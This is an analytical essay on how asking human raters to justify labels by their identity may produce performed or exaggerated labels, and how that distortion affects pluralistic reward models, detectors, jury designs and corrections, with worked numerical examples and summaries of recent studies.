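Researchers could learn more about individual raters by giving each one both conditions. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend that, in some experiments, researchers contact participants again with what looks like an unrelated study. Weeks after a job with identity questions, raters could receive another job, under a different name, that includes similar posts and asks only for scores. This would mislead them about who is asking and why, and some wouldn't come back.

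The two sets of scores would differ even if nobody had performed, because the same person doesn't score similar posts identically. Suppose a rater's scores for equally harmful posts have a standard deviation of 0.8. With ten posts under each condition, a developer could reliably detect only a shift of about a full point or more. Detecting a shift of 0.34, the average rise in the conversation experiment, would take about 87 posts under each condition. And if the developer tested 1,000 raters who had not changed, using the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 50 of them would still appear to have changed.

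De Quidt and colleagues suggest openly telling participants at the end of a study what the researchers expect, then repeating a few questions to see who is most easily swayed. A rater who moves from 3 to 4 after reading this statement is open to influence, but the change doesn't prove that anything had influenced her earlier 3.

### Desirability scales, response times and consistency

Psychologists have tried to measure people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. The best-known questionnaire, which Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published in 1960, lists flattering but improbable statements, such as never having intensely disliked anyone. A person who claims many of these virtues is supposedly showing that tendency. There is some evidence that such scales pick up something real. In one study that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, a forgiving introduction made no difference overall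 to how much sexual media people said they used, but it led high scorers on a desirability scale to report more.

People can score high on desirability scales because they really are unusually kind and patient. In 1983 the psychologists Robert McCrae and Paul Costa compared people's descriptions of their own personality with descriptions by their spouses. Correcting for desirability scores generally moved the two further apart, though it should have brought them closer together if the scores measured only flattery. Bursztyn and colleagues raise a related problem for experiments, which is that high scorers may respond differently to a treatment because their preferences differ, rather than because they care more about approval.

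These scales also measure a wish for general approval, so they may miss a rater who performs for one group, since she has no need to claim that she never dislikes anyone. They would be more likely to flag a devout and courteous rater whose labels were all sincere.

Response times are probably a weak sign of insincerity when raters have to write explanations. In 2017 Kristina Suchotzki and colleagues pooled laboratory studies of lying and found that lies took longer than true answers, though the difference shrank a great deal when people tried to beat the test. Those tests use short questions and measure fractions of a second. In the experiment by Munir and colleagues, raters spent more than three minutes on each post, presumably mostly on writing fifty words, so a slight hesitation over the score would be lost among the pauses in writing. A sincere rater who is trying to recall what happened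 at school may also take longer than one who repeats a stock phrase.

Consistency checks help detect careless raters but may favour performers. A rater who adds a point to her rating of every post about Muslims, because she thinks a Muslim should, will be consistent. A rater who goes by her own reaction to each post may give a 2 to a remark about school dinners and a 5 to a similar remark about prayer times, because someone once said the second to her. Developers who drop the less consistent rater will keep the distorted labels.

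### Scoring raters against each other

Peer prediction can reward raters without a correct answer, by comparing their answers with other people's. The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each rater says whether the post is harmful and also predicts what share of the others will say so. The method pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

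score for an answer = ln(share who gave it / share that people predicted on average)

Suppose 40 per cent of raters call the post harmful, but the average prediction among all raters was 30 per cent. A "harmful" label then earns ln(40/30), or +0.29, and a "not harmful" label earns ln(60/70), or −0.15. A second part of the payment rewards accurate predictions.

This can encourage honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A rater who finds the post harmful will usually predict a higher share of "harmful" labels than a rater who doesn't. She should therefore expect the average prediction, which includes guesses from raters who disagree with her, to be too low, and her own answer to be surprisingly common. Those who disagree can reason the same way. Prelec proved that honesty is then each rater's best policy if there are many raters, the others are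 honest, and all of them would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

The last condition disadvantages minorities who know that they are unusual. A Muslim teacher might be sure that only 10 per cent of Muslim raters share her view that the post is harmless, and that the others will guess 15 per cent. If she is right, her honest answer will score ln(10/15), or −0.41, and the majority's answer will score ln(90/85), or +0.06, so she does better by pretending to agree with the majority. Even where honesty scores best on average, a low score doesn't show that anyone lied, because an honest opinion can be rarer than people guessed.

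The method has a different weakness when a whole group performs. Suppose 30 per cent of a group privately find the post harmful but 70 per cent say they do.

| What raters predict | Score for "harmful" | Score for "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% will say "harmful" | +0.15 | −0.29 |
| 70% will say "harmful" | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the method pays the performers and penalises the honest raters. In the second, everyone has predicted the performance, so all the scores are zero. The calculation uses only reports and predictions about reports, so it has no link to private judgement once most people stop reporting theirs. Raters must also understand how they are paid, and Bursztyn and colleagues cite evidence that complicated payment rules can make answers less truthful.

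### Repeated sentences and machine-written reasons

Written reasons give a developer more to examine than a score does, but people tend to correct poorly for bias in what others tell them, as Braghieri's students did. In the experiment by Brownback and colleagues, 271 people saw a sample of either real choices or unpaid claims, then predicted how others would really behave. They rightly gave the claims less weight, but they didn't discount the most inflated claims any more than the others, although the panel's ratings suggest that students knew which actions sounded virtuous.

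Counting something specific can help detect performance and strategy. Two coders working with Munir and colleagues compared each of 120 reasons with the narrative of the rater who gave it. The 12 raters had all gone through the conversation.

| How the reason related to the narrative | Share of the 120 reasons |
|---|---|
| No visible link | 44.2% |
| Applied a theme from the narrative to the post | 36.7% |
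| Added a fixed sentence whatever the post said | 16.7% |
| Reused the narrative's wording almost exactly | 2.5% |

The fixed sentences all came from the two raters who ended every reason the same way. Munir and colleagues recommend tracking how often each worker repeats themselves, because this is easy to compute and distinguishes workers who are engaged from those who only appear to be. Repetition does show that a sentence wasn't written in response to a particular post. But the sentence may still be true, and the rater may have chosen every score with care before adding it to reach fifty words. The measure would also miss a more skilful performer who varied the wording.

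A rater can now use a chatbot to vary the wording of her explanations. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*, Guntuku (2026) linked workers' donated ChatGPT histories to their records on a research platform. All of these workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68 per cent had used it on at least one study, but it had helped with only 1 per cent of their 712,930 submissions. That share had not detectably risen in more than three years. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

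That rate is low, but it covers all kinds of study. Workers have more reason to use AI when a job demands fifty words about their background for every post than when it asks them to tick boxes. People who volunteer their chat histories may also have less to hide. Workers who used AI were almost always paid, even when the instructions had forbidden its use. Half of the assisted submissions involved answers from a fixed set of options, which the platform's detector for written text doesn't cover, so a worker could have a chatbot choose a harm score undetected.

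Open invitations fare much worse. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that bots generated 76 per cent of the responses to a British government consultation on smoking. Anyone could respond, and someone evidently wanted to influence the result. A labelling project that invited the public to shape a chatbot would resemble that consultation more than a screened panel of paid workers.

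Machine-written answers can resemble identity performance. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that AI-simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. If raters let a chatbot answer as "a Muslim woman" or "a working-class man", the groups' answers could diverge without any rater intending it.

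Munir and colleagues asked raters to use their own words, disabled pasting and relied on Prolific to catch suspiciously fast submissions, but a rater can still retype a chatbot's paragraph at a natural speed. Prolific also sells stronger protection. According to its *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the company offers researchers double their money back for submissions by AI agents, but only if its own checks flag them. Another Pew study, Mercer (2026), *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data but that no single method of finding them is reliable.

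Knowing that a chatbot wrote a rater's reason wouldn't show whether the reason was performed. A migrant who isn't confident in English may ask a chatbot to tidy up a true story, and a fluent writer can invent a false one without help.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 70 per cent of performed reasons and clears 80 per cent of sincere ones. It checks 1,000 reasons, of which 100 are performed.

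| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Sincere | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 250 flagged reasons, or 28 per cent, are performed, because the detector wrongly flags a fifth of sincere reasons and these outnumber performed ones nine to one. If the developer deletes everything it flags, the performed share falls from 10 to 4 per cent, but 180 sincere reasons are lost. For half of its flags to be right, the detector would have to leave about 92 per cent of sincere reasons unflagged, and for nine in ten to be right, about 99 per cent. Flags are less reliable when the problem is rarer. If 1 per cent of reasons were machine-written, the rate Guntuku found for AI help in general, a detector of machine-written text with the same accuracy would be right in about 3 per cent of its flags.

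A second, independent detector of the same quality would help. The two detectors would agree in flagging 49 performed reasons and 36 sincere ones, so 58 per cent of the reasons flagged by both would be performed. But two detectors that both react to stock phrases would not be independent, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

The same poor detector is quite good at measuring the group. If p is the share of performed reasons, then

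share flagged = 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p)

Since the detector flagged 25 per cent of the reasons, the estimated share that are performed, p, is 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 3 points. The developer can therefore estimate how many reasons are performed but can't tell which ones. The estimate depends on knowing the detector's error rates. If the detector actually clears 85 per cent of sincere reasons, the same 250 flags would mean that 18 per cent are performed.

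Nobody knows how accurately performed identity-based justifications can be detected, because measuring this would require a collection of reasons known to be performed. Researchers could ask people to fake some, but a person who fakes on request may write differently from one who exaggerates a real grievance to please a requester. Coders can agree on what a text contains. The two coders in Munir and colleagues' study agreed almost perfectly on whether a reason cited the rater's own position, but their agreement doesn't show whether the position or the story was real.

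### Doubting a rater's account of her own life

Each of the 180 honest raters in the example wrote something personal and came under suspicion for it. Some of these accounts are painful. Several raters in Munir and colleagues' study disclosed discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. If a requester rejects such a reason as inauthentic, the rater loses pay and her approval record suffers slightly. She also learns that someone read about a painful experience of hers and decided she had made it up.

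The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker less than the speaker deserves. A detector could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose it clears 85 per cent of sincere reasons written by native English speakers but only 60 per cent of those written by people who learned English later, perhaps because they rely more on set phrases. It would then wrongly flag the second group more than two and a half times as often. If the developer deleted everything flagged, a project meant to represent migrants would lose two fifths of the sincere reasons from those who learned English later.

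Vague answers are also poor evidence that a rater is making things up. In six of the 12 conversations that Munir and colleagues' coders examined, raters gave mostly short, general answers, even though they had passed the screening and the model repeatedly prompted them for specific memories. People may have little to say about their background, or may not want to discuss it with a stranger.

One case from the same study shows how hard it is to overrule a rater's own explanation. After labelling, raters saw how others had scored the same posts and explained why they differed. A rater who was an immigrant attributed the difference to education, not immigration, although their written reasons had repeatedly relied on recognising familiar political talk. Munir and colleagues take this as a sign that people's accounts of how their position influences them aren't always accurate. They may be right,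 since people are often wrong about the causes of their own judgements. But someone can learn to recognise political slogans at university, and the rater had a lifetime of experience to draw on, while the coders had only ten short paragraphs.

Believing every rater also harms members of the group whose real opinions an exaggerated label misrepresents. A developer can reduce both harms by paying for every completed reason and using flags to choose which posts to recheck, rather than which raters to question. If the detector flags an unusual number of reasons for one post, a fresh sample from the same group can score that post anonymously, without being asked for reasons. A large difference between the two sets of scores would show that the first set depended on how the developer had asked, and no rater would have to prove that her story was true.

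## What the distortion does to pluralistic reward models

Developers who don't recheck suspicious labels will train on whatever the raters entered. Suppose members of a group choose between answers a and b, and a's score for them is privately higher than b's by D. If P is the share who would choose a in private, the Bradley-Terry formula can be rearranged as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = D

The left side is the log-odds of choosing a. If performance adds d to the log-odds, the recorded share P′ satisfies

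ln(P′ / (1 − P′)) = D + d

Training fits the score gap that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is D + d. For example, if D is 0.4, 60 per cent of the group prefer a in private. If d is 0.5, the recorded share rises to 71 per cent and the fitted gap to 0.9.

Collecting more labels only makes the developers more certain of the wrong number. With 100 independent comparisons, the 95 per cent interval around 0.9 runs from about 0.47 to 1.33, and with 10,000 it runs from 0.86 to 0.94. The developers also can't tell from the choices how much of the 0.9 is performance, because a group with a true difference of 0.9 and no performers would produce the same data.

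The distortion occurs even if only some raters perform. If a fifth of them always choose a and the rest answer honestly, the share choosing a rises from 60 to 68 per cent, which makes d about 0.35. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, derive a similar result for raters whose judgement changes under stressful working conditions. In one illustration, a fifth of the labels are 15 percentage points more likely to favour one answer, which turns an even split into 53 to 47 and raises the fitted gap from 0 to 0.12. They have not measured these quantities in real raters.

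They also show that when raters who work under the same conditions make similar errors, the average shift stays the same, but the sample contains less information than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 and the correlation within each cluster is 0.1, their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. Raters who answer the same screening question and read the same instructions about identity might also make correlated errors.

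Training the chatbot can magnify the error. Developers usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, with a penalty of strength λ. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, which real training only approximates, an error of d in the score gap multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving a rather than b by exp(d/λ). If λ is 0.5 and the original chatbot gave both answers equally often, training on the group's private scores would make it choose a 69 per cent of the time, and training on the distorted scores would make it do so 86 per cent of the time.

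### Wider and narrower gaps between groups

Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Group 1 mildly prefers a, with a true difference of 0.4, and group 2 slightly prefers b, with a true difference of −0.2.

| Shift from performance | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| +0.5 in both groups | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| +0.5 in group 1, −0.5 in group 2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
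| +0.1 in group 1, +0.5 in group 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

When both groups shift by +0.5, the gap between them is still correct, but group 2 now appears to prefer a. A chatbot trained on group 2's score alone would usually give that group's members the answer they like less. When the groups shift in opposite directions, each group's preferred answer is still recorded correctly and the average score is unchanged, but a mild disagreement looks like a sharp one. In private, 60 per cent of group 1 and 45 per cent of group 2 would choose a, but the recorded shares are 71 and 33 per cent.

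The last row resembles Braghieri's findings on two campuses, where both political camps moved towards the same norm but one moved further. In that row's case, the groups seem to agree when they don't, so a developer might decide that one score is enough for both.

A pluralistic reward model uses each group's own score, so both equal and opposite shifts in those scores can damage it. A pooled reward model is fairly safe from opposite shifts because they cancel out in the average, and equal shifts don't change the measured gap between groups.

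The experiment in which raters talked about their lives before labelling produced results that look like both kinds of shift. On the religious posts, harm scores rose while their spread hardly changed, as if everyone had shifted the same way. On the gender posts, the average hardly moved but the spread grew, as if raters had shifted in opposite directions. But the spread was measured across individual raters, not between groups. Half of the raters who labelled the gender posts were heterosexual men, and the other half were women or people with other orientations or gender identities. The spread could have grown because these halves moved apart, or because people within each half moved both ways, which may have left the gap between the halves unchanged. Munir and colleagues don't report the two halves' harm scores on these posts separately, and with only six people from each half in each condition,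 the comparison would be weak evidence. The shifts may also have been sincere rather than strategic or performative.

Impostors who label posts as they see them have the opposite effect from raters who exaggerate their group's views, because they make the group look more like everyone else:

recorded gap = true gap × (1 − share of impostors)

Impostors can make up 71 per cent of the raters accepted for a small group, as calculated earlier for rare groups. Suppose real members give a set of posts an average harm score of 4 and outsiders give it 3, so the true gap is 1.0. If the impostors give their own scores, the group's recorded average is 3.29 and the gap shrinks to 0.29. If they all answer as they imagine a member would and enter 5, the average is 4.71 and the gap grows to 1.71. Requiring raters to justify each label as members of the group could therefore make the recorded gap too large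 instead of too small.

### How the error affects each design

If the developers fit one score per group, all of d goes into that group's score. This design also assumes that one score can represent the group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of attitudes to reclaimed slurs, objects that even comparing a group's members with outsiders flattens the differences among the members. Performative answers can hide this problem. If members who privately disagree with the group's norm give the approved answer, recorded disagreement falls and a single score seems to fit well.

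A jury dilutes the error if it averages its members' scores. If a group holds three of twelve seats, a shift of 0.5 in the group's scores moves the jury's average by 0.125. If the jury votes instead, the shift may have no effect or may reverse the result. Suppose the other nine jurors split five to four for b, and two of the group's three jurors privately prefer b. If everyone votes by private preference, b wins seven to five. If all three vote for a because they think members of their group should, a wins seven to five.

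Drawing many juries reduces the effect of which raters happen to be chosen, but it doesn't remove the error. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, each draw samples new raters and fits their weights from scratch. The raters are simulated, and each answers 20 comparisons according to the Bradley-Terry formula with their own true weights. The simulation therefore assumes honest raters and can't show how such juries would handle performative answers.

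The worst-off rule can let one group's distortion decide the outcome. Suppose a chatbot can be strict or lenient with jokes about religion, and the developers have put the groups' scores on a common scale.

| Group | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims, in private | 3 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 1.5 | 3 |

The lower of the two groups' scores is 1.5 for strict and 2 for lenient, so the rule picks lenient, the option whose lower score is higher. If performative answers reduce the Muslims' recorded score for lenient to 1, the rule picks strict, and everyone else's score drops from 3 to 1.5. Strategic raters could cause the same change on purpose, but these raters may only have wanted to sound loyal.

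The error can also run the other way, when raters play down their complaints. If the Muslim raters privately valued the lenient chatbot at only 1 but recorded a 2 to avoid seeming easily offended, the rule would pick the lenient chatbot when it should have picked the strict one, failing the worst-off group it is meant to protect.

The common scale is another weakness. Bradley-Terry scores measure only the gaps between the options a group rates, so developers who want to compare groups have to choose a zero point and a unit themselves. If nearly all of a group's members give the approved answer, its score gaps will be large, and it may seem to care more than a group whose members answer honestly and disagree.

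Fitting a separate model to each rater at least keeps one rater's performative answers from changing the scores predicted for the others. If the developers later learn that a rater was an impostor, they can remove her model without refitting the rest. But a rater who adds a point to her rating of every post about her religion is easy to predict, so her model will look accurate. Developers usually test such a model on labels they held back from training, and the test can't detect the extra point because the same person gave those labels in answer to the same request and added the point to them too.

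### Models that read the reasons

Munir and colleagues suggest giving the narratives from their procedure to models of individual raters, since a narrative can include details that no form covers. Raters reviewed these narratives, but a language model wrote them from the conversations, and some included details the conversation did not support. Arzberger and colleagues propose using raters' accounts of their social position selectively in alignment. Neither group trained a model this way, so the following risk is a prediction.

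Suppose a model learns to predict harm scores from the post, the rater's group and her written reason. If Muslim raters who enter a 4 or 5 often write that a post is hurtful "as a Muslim", the phrase strongly predicts a high score. The model can then predict scores well while learning little about which posts upset Muslims.

When the developers use the model to score a chatbot's answers, there is no rater to write a reason. They might have a language model write one on behalf of "a Muslim user", and it would probably produce the same stock phrases. Or they might train the reward model to prefer answers that respect the concerns raters wrote about, but then an answer could score well just by repeating the raters' phrasing. The chatbot would learn to imitate the raters' performative reasons. A Muslim user who wanted figures when she asked whether her school's budget was fair might instead get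 a paragraph about feeling unwelcome.

No study seems to have traced this whole process, but there is evidence that some reward models stereotype groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested whether telling reward models to judge as a member of a group brings them closer to that group's opinions, and found no reliable improvement. With such instructions, two of the five models tested for stereotyping became more likely to reward stereotyped text, two barely changed, and one became less likely to do so.

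Language models asked to predict a group's ratings show a similar pattern. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine models predicted ratings of offensiveness and politeness, with and without naming a group. Naming the group sometimes helped. It improved GPT-3.5's predictions of how offensive Black participants found a text, for instance, but made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at predicting Black participants' politeness ratings. Newer models may do better, but the result shows why developers shouldn't assume that naming a group will make a model predict that group's opinions accurately.

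A model may also misread people whose preferences sound unflattering. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a language model inferred personality traits from users' stated preferences. It identified every high trait correctly, but was right about low traits, such as a preference for routine over new experiences, at most 40 per cent of the time. *PACIFIC* attributes this to a desirability bias learned in RLHF. If so, a model could misread a sincere reason that sounds closed-minded, even if the rater was willing to write it.

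Reasons can also make a model more accurate by revealing who wrote them. If a rater ends every reason with the same sentence, as two did in the experiment by Munir and colleagues, a model could learn to recognise that sentence and predict the rater's usual score without learning anything about the post or about people like her.

### What identity adds to prediction

Developers accept these risks because they expect identity to help predict what people want. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with 147,648 labels from 2,614 American raters across five tasks, including judging whether a message was offensive or a chatbot conversation was safe. They trained a language model to predict each rater's label from the text alone, or from the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

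Orlikowski and colleagues found that when a model had already seen other labels from the same raters, demographic information improved its predictions a little and a number identifying each rater improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number gave no further benefit. For raters the model had never seen, neither helped noticeably. Demographics helped mainly with raters whose combination of characteristics was unique, which suggests that the model was using those characteristics to identify individual raters.

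However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and others in which demographics improved predictions and identifying numbers made them worse. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) also reports better predictions of how opinion is distributed when a model organises its perspectives by demographic structure. These results are compatible with weak predictions for individuals, because a model can estimate that 60 per cent of a group will object to a post without being able to predict which members will.

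Written information about a person can be more useful than demographics. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) studies a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. It predicts commenters' verdicts from up to five of their earlier comments, usually the ones most similar to the new post. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect. These scores give the two verdicts equal weight, although about 70 per cent of verdicts cleared the person asking.

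| Earlier comments used | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0 |
| Comments mentioning relationships | 56.0 |
| Comments mentioning experiences | 56.1 |
| Comments mentioning attitudes | 57.4 |
| Five random comments | 58.1 |
| Comments mentioning demographics | 58.6 |
| Five similar comments from the full pool | 62.6 |

Comments that mentioned demographics did best of the four types, but only half a point better than five random comments. The best predictor was what the person had written about similar situations, and three quarters of those comments fell into none of the four types. Comments about experiences added almost nothing, but this may be weak evidence against collecting lived experience, because the category covered hobbies, possessions and work, and a quarter of the examples the researchers checked by hand were not clear disclosures. People had volunteered all these comments under pseudonyms,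 so the comments may be less tailored than reasons written for a paying requester.

The two studies support asking raters for more labels over asking them more about themselves. They also suggest that testing whether an identity question works could mislead developers. If the question leads raters to perform their identities, their labels will follow group lines more closely, so identity will predict them better. The improvement would look like proof that the question had revealed something important, even though the question had created the pattern.

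Differences between groups' labels carry over into trained models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. They trained separate models on different groups' ratings and averaged the results over seven types of model.

| Models compared | Measure | Difference |
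|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The differences are small, at 3 to 5 percentage points, but are unlikely to be due to chance. Women found the answers more toxic than men did, and the models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers. So if a group overstated how harmful it found a set of answers, a model trained on its ratings might well become more cautious too.

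The study can't show whether any of the differences came from performative answers. Ali and colleagues told participants that their ratings would help train future models, and the ultimatum-game experiments found that people act differently when they know their responses will be used for training. Agreement within each group was modest, so the models reflect the average of people who often disagreed.

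Ali and colleagues also found that training on all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority rating. This is a good argument for keeping disagreement, but a less toxic model isn't necessarily closer to what its raters privately think. Exaggerated harm scores could also reduce toxicity, so some distortion would appear as an improvement on this measure.

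### Should developers aim for private judgements?

So far d has counted as an error, but one could argue that a public, considered judgement is a better target than a private one. People hold some views that they wouldn't defend publicly. A rater who is amused by a joke about immigrants may still believe that a chatbot shouldn't tell it, and knowing that someone will read his answer may remind him of this. Having to give reasons can also make people think harder. On this view, a chatbot used by millions should follow the standards that people are willing to state openly.

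The findings of Ghafouri and colleagues support this case because they suggest that many raters have no settled private judgement. One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite reply, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The typical rater in that dataset gave clearly different scores to more than half of the similar pairs they had rated. If people form a judgement only when asked, an anonymous label isn't automatically more genuine than a public one.

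But a public judgement isn't always a considered one. A rater who enters a 5 to protect her pay hasn't thought harder about the post, and neither has one who repeats what she believes her community expects. Her answer may also depend on which audience she has in mind. A developer who wants considered judgements could take steps that asking raters to explain a score by their identity doesn't include, such as giving them opposing arguments and time to think, making clear that pay doesn't depend on the answer, and asking again later.

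The reply also creates a problem for pluralism. Suppose 30 per cent of a group privately disagree with its norm, but only 10 per cent will say so. A model built on public statements would fail to represent most of the dissenters, much as a pooled model fails to represent minorities. The dissenters it misses may be the people who most want to ask a chatbot something they can't ask at the mosque or at home.

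The better target for a reward model therefore depends on its use. For the rules of a public forum, people's openly stated standards seem a reasonable guide, since members have to justify the rules to each other. For private advice, what people would choose when unobserved matters more. Developers could collect both kinds of judgement and keep them separate, but only if they know which kind each label records.

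Whoever writes the question would also gain power over the target. Munir and colleagues warn that someone could use a procedure that reliably changes harm scores to manufacture a desired result. They think the wider spread of labels under their procedure offers partial protection. That spread would not protect against a question that pushed groups apart, because such a question would also widen it.

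### Correcting the scores

Developers could estimate d by having a random sample of each group label some items anonymously. If a group's score gap is 0.9 in the main data and 0.4 in the anonymous sample, they could estimate d as 0.5 and subtract it.

Two anonymous samples are a better design than one sample that leaves out the identity question, because a correction based on that one sample would remove sincere changes along with performed ones.

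| Conditions | Score gap |
|---|---|
| Identified, with the identity question | 0.9 |
| Anonymous, with the identity question | 0.7 |
| Anonymous, without it | 0.4 |

In this invented result, 0.2 of the shift disappears when raters answer in private, so the developers can treat that part as performance. The other 0.3 remains. It may come from relevant memories or from looking for something easy to write, and the samples don't distinguish between the two. The developers would have to decide whether to aim for 0.7 or 0.4.

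The correction is also imprecise. An estimated gap of about 0.4 has a standard error of 0.10 with 400 anonymous comparisons and 0.20 with 100. If the real distortion is only 0.1, a correction based on 100 comparisons will usually add more error than it removes. The distortion may also differ by subject, since raters may perform on posts about religion but not on posts about taxes. With five groups, ten subjects and 400 comparisons for each combination, every anonymous condition would need 20,000 comparisons.

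Anonymity doesn't stop strategic exaggeration, because an anonymous label can still influence the model. The developers could promise not to train on the anonymous sample, but using it to correct the scores would break the spirit of that promise. A rater who understood the procedure could also exaggerate in both samples, and comparing them would then not reveal the exaggeration.

More flexible statistical models cannot replace such a sample. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that existing methods could handle the problem by giving each rater or item its own parameters, and reply that a missing opinion and a weak one need different treatment, not just more parameters. Performance poses a simpler problem. If a rater's labels contain only the sum D + d, an extra parameter for d can take any value as long as D changes to match.

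If the developers can't estimate d, they can at least test how much it matters. Suppose they believe performative answers could shift a group's score gap by up to 0.5 in either direction.

| Recorded gap | Possible true gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.4 | The group prefers a |
| 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.8 | The group may prefer either |

The difference between two groups' scores is less certain than either score, because both could be wrong. If each score could be off by up to 0.5 in either direction, a recorded difference of 1.6 could be anything from 0.6 to 2.6. If the developers know that both scores shifted by the same amount in the same direction, the difference is exactly 1.6. Otherwise, they could train one version of the chatbot at each end of the range, and give the groups separate answers only if their preferences differ in both versions. This avoids claiming more than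 the data can support, but developers need some basis for the limit of 0.5, and one who picks a small enough limit can make any result look secure.

If developers kept raters' written reasons out of the training data, a reward model wouldn't learn stock phrases from them or give extra weight to a moving story. Developers could still read the reasons to find badly worded questions or harms they had overlooked. The model would lose little useful information if a rater's past labels predict her later ones better than her description of herself does, as the results of Orlikowski and colleagues suggest. But leaving out the reasons wouldn't correct a label that a rater changed because she knew she would have to explain it. To prevent that, developers would have to collect the labels before telling raters that they will be asked for reasons.

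### Replacing raters with models

Using a language model as the rater doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The model has no friends to please or pay to lose, but it can learn a bias towards acceptable answers because developers train it on what people write and approve of. Kotte (2026) tested three small open models on six kinds of labelling task in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, using tweets that people had already labelled.

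The models erred in different directions. Zephyr missed 73 per cent of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3 per cent of the others. In another task, Mistral wrongly labelled 60 per cent of the harmless tweets as hate speech, and Qwen 53 per cent. On abortion, all three models understated opposition and overused the neutral label. People had labelled 67.5 per cent of the tweets as opposed to abortion, but Zephyr labelled 27.9 per cent that way and the other two models 43.9 per cent each.

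Zephyr labelled 43.0 per cent of tweets as hate speech, the same share as in the human labels, but it missed 32 per cent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24 per cent of the others. These errors cancelled out in the total, as opposite shifts in different groups do in an average.

Kotte also tried instructions that stressed safety, described the model as an impersonal labelling function or let it reason first. None worked for all three models, and the safety instruction made Mistral understate opposition to abortion even more. These models are far weaker than current ones, so their error rates may not apply to the systems developers would use now. The direction of the bias could still vary between newer models, so a developer who switched between them might change a group's apparent opinion without noticing.

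Kotte recommends checking a model against a small set of trusted labels before using it widely, and counting missed harm and false alarms separately. But the trusted labels have to come from people. If those people performed when they labelled the tweets, a model that matched their labels perfectly would reproduce their performance, and a model closer to their private judgements would appear to make mistakes.
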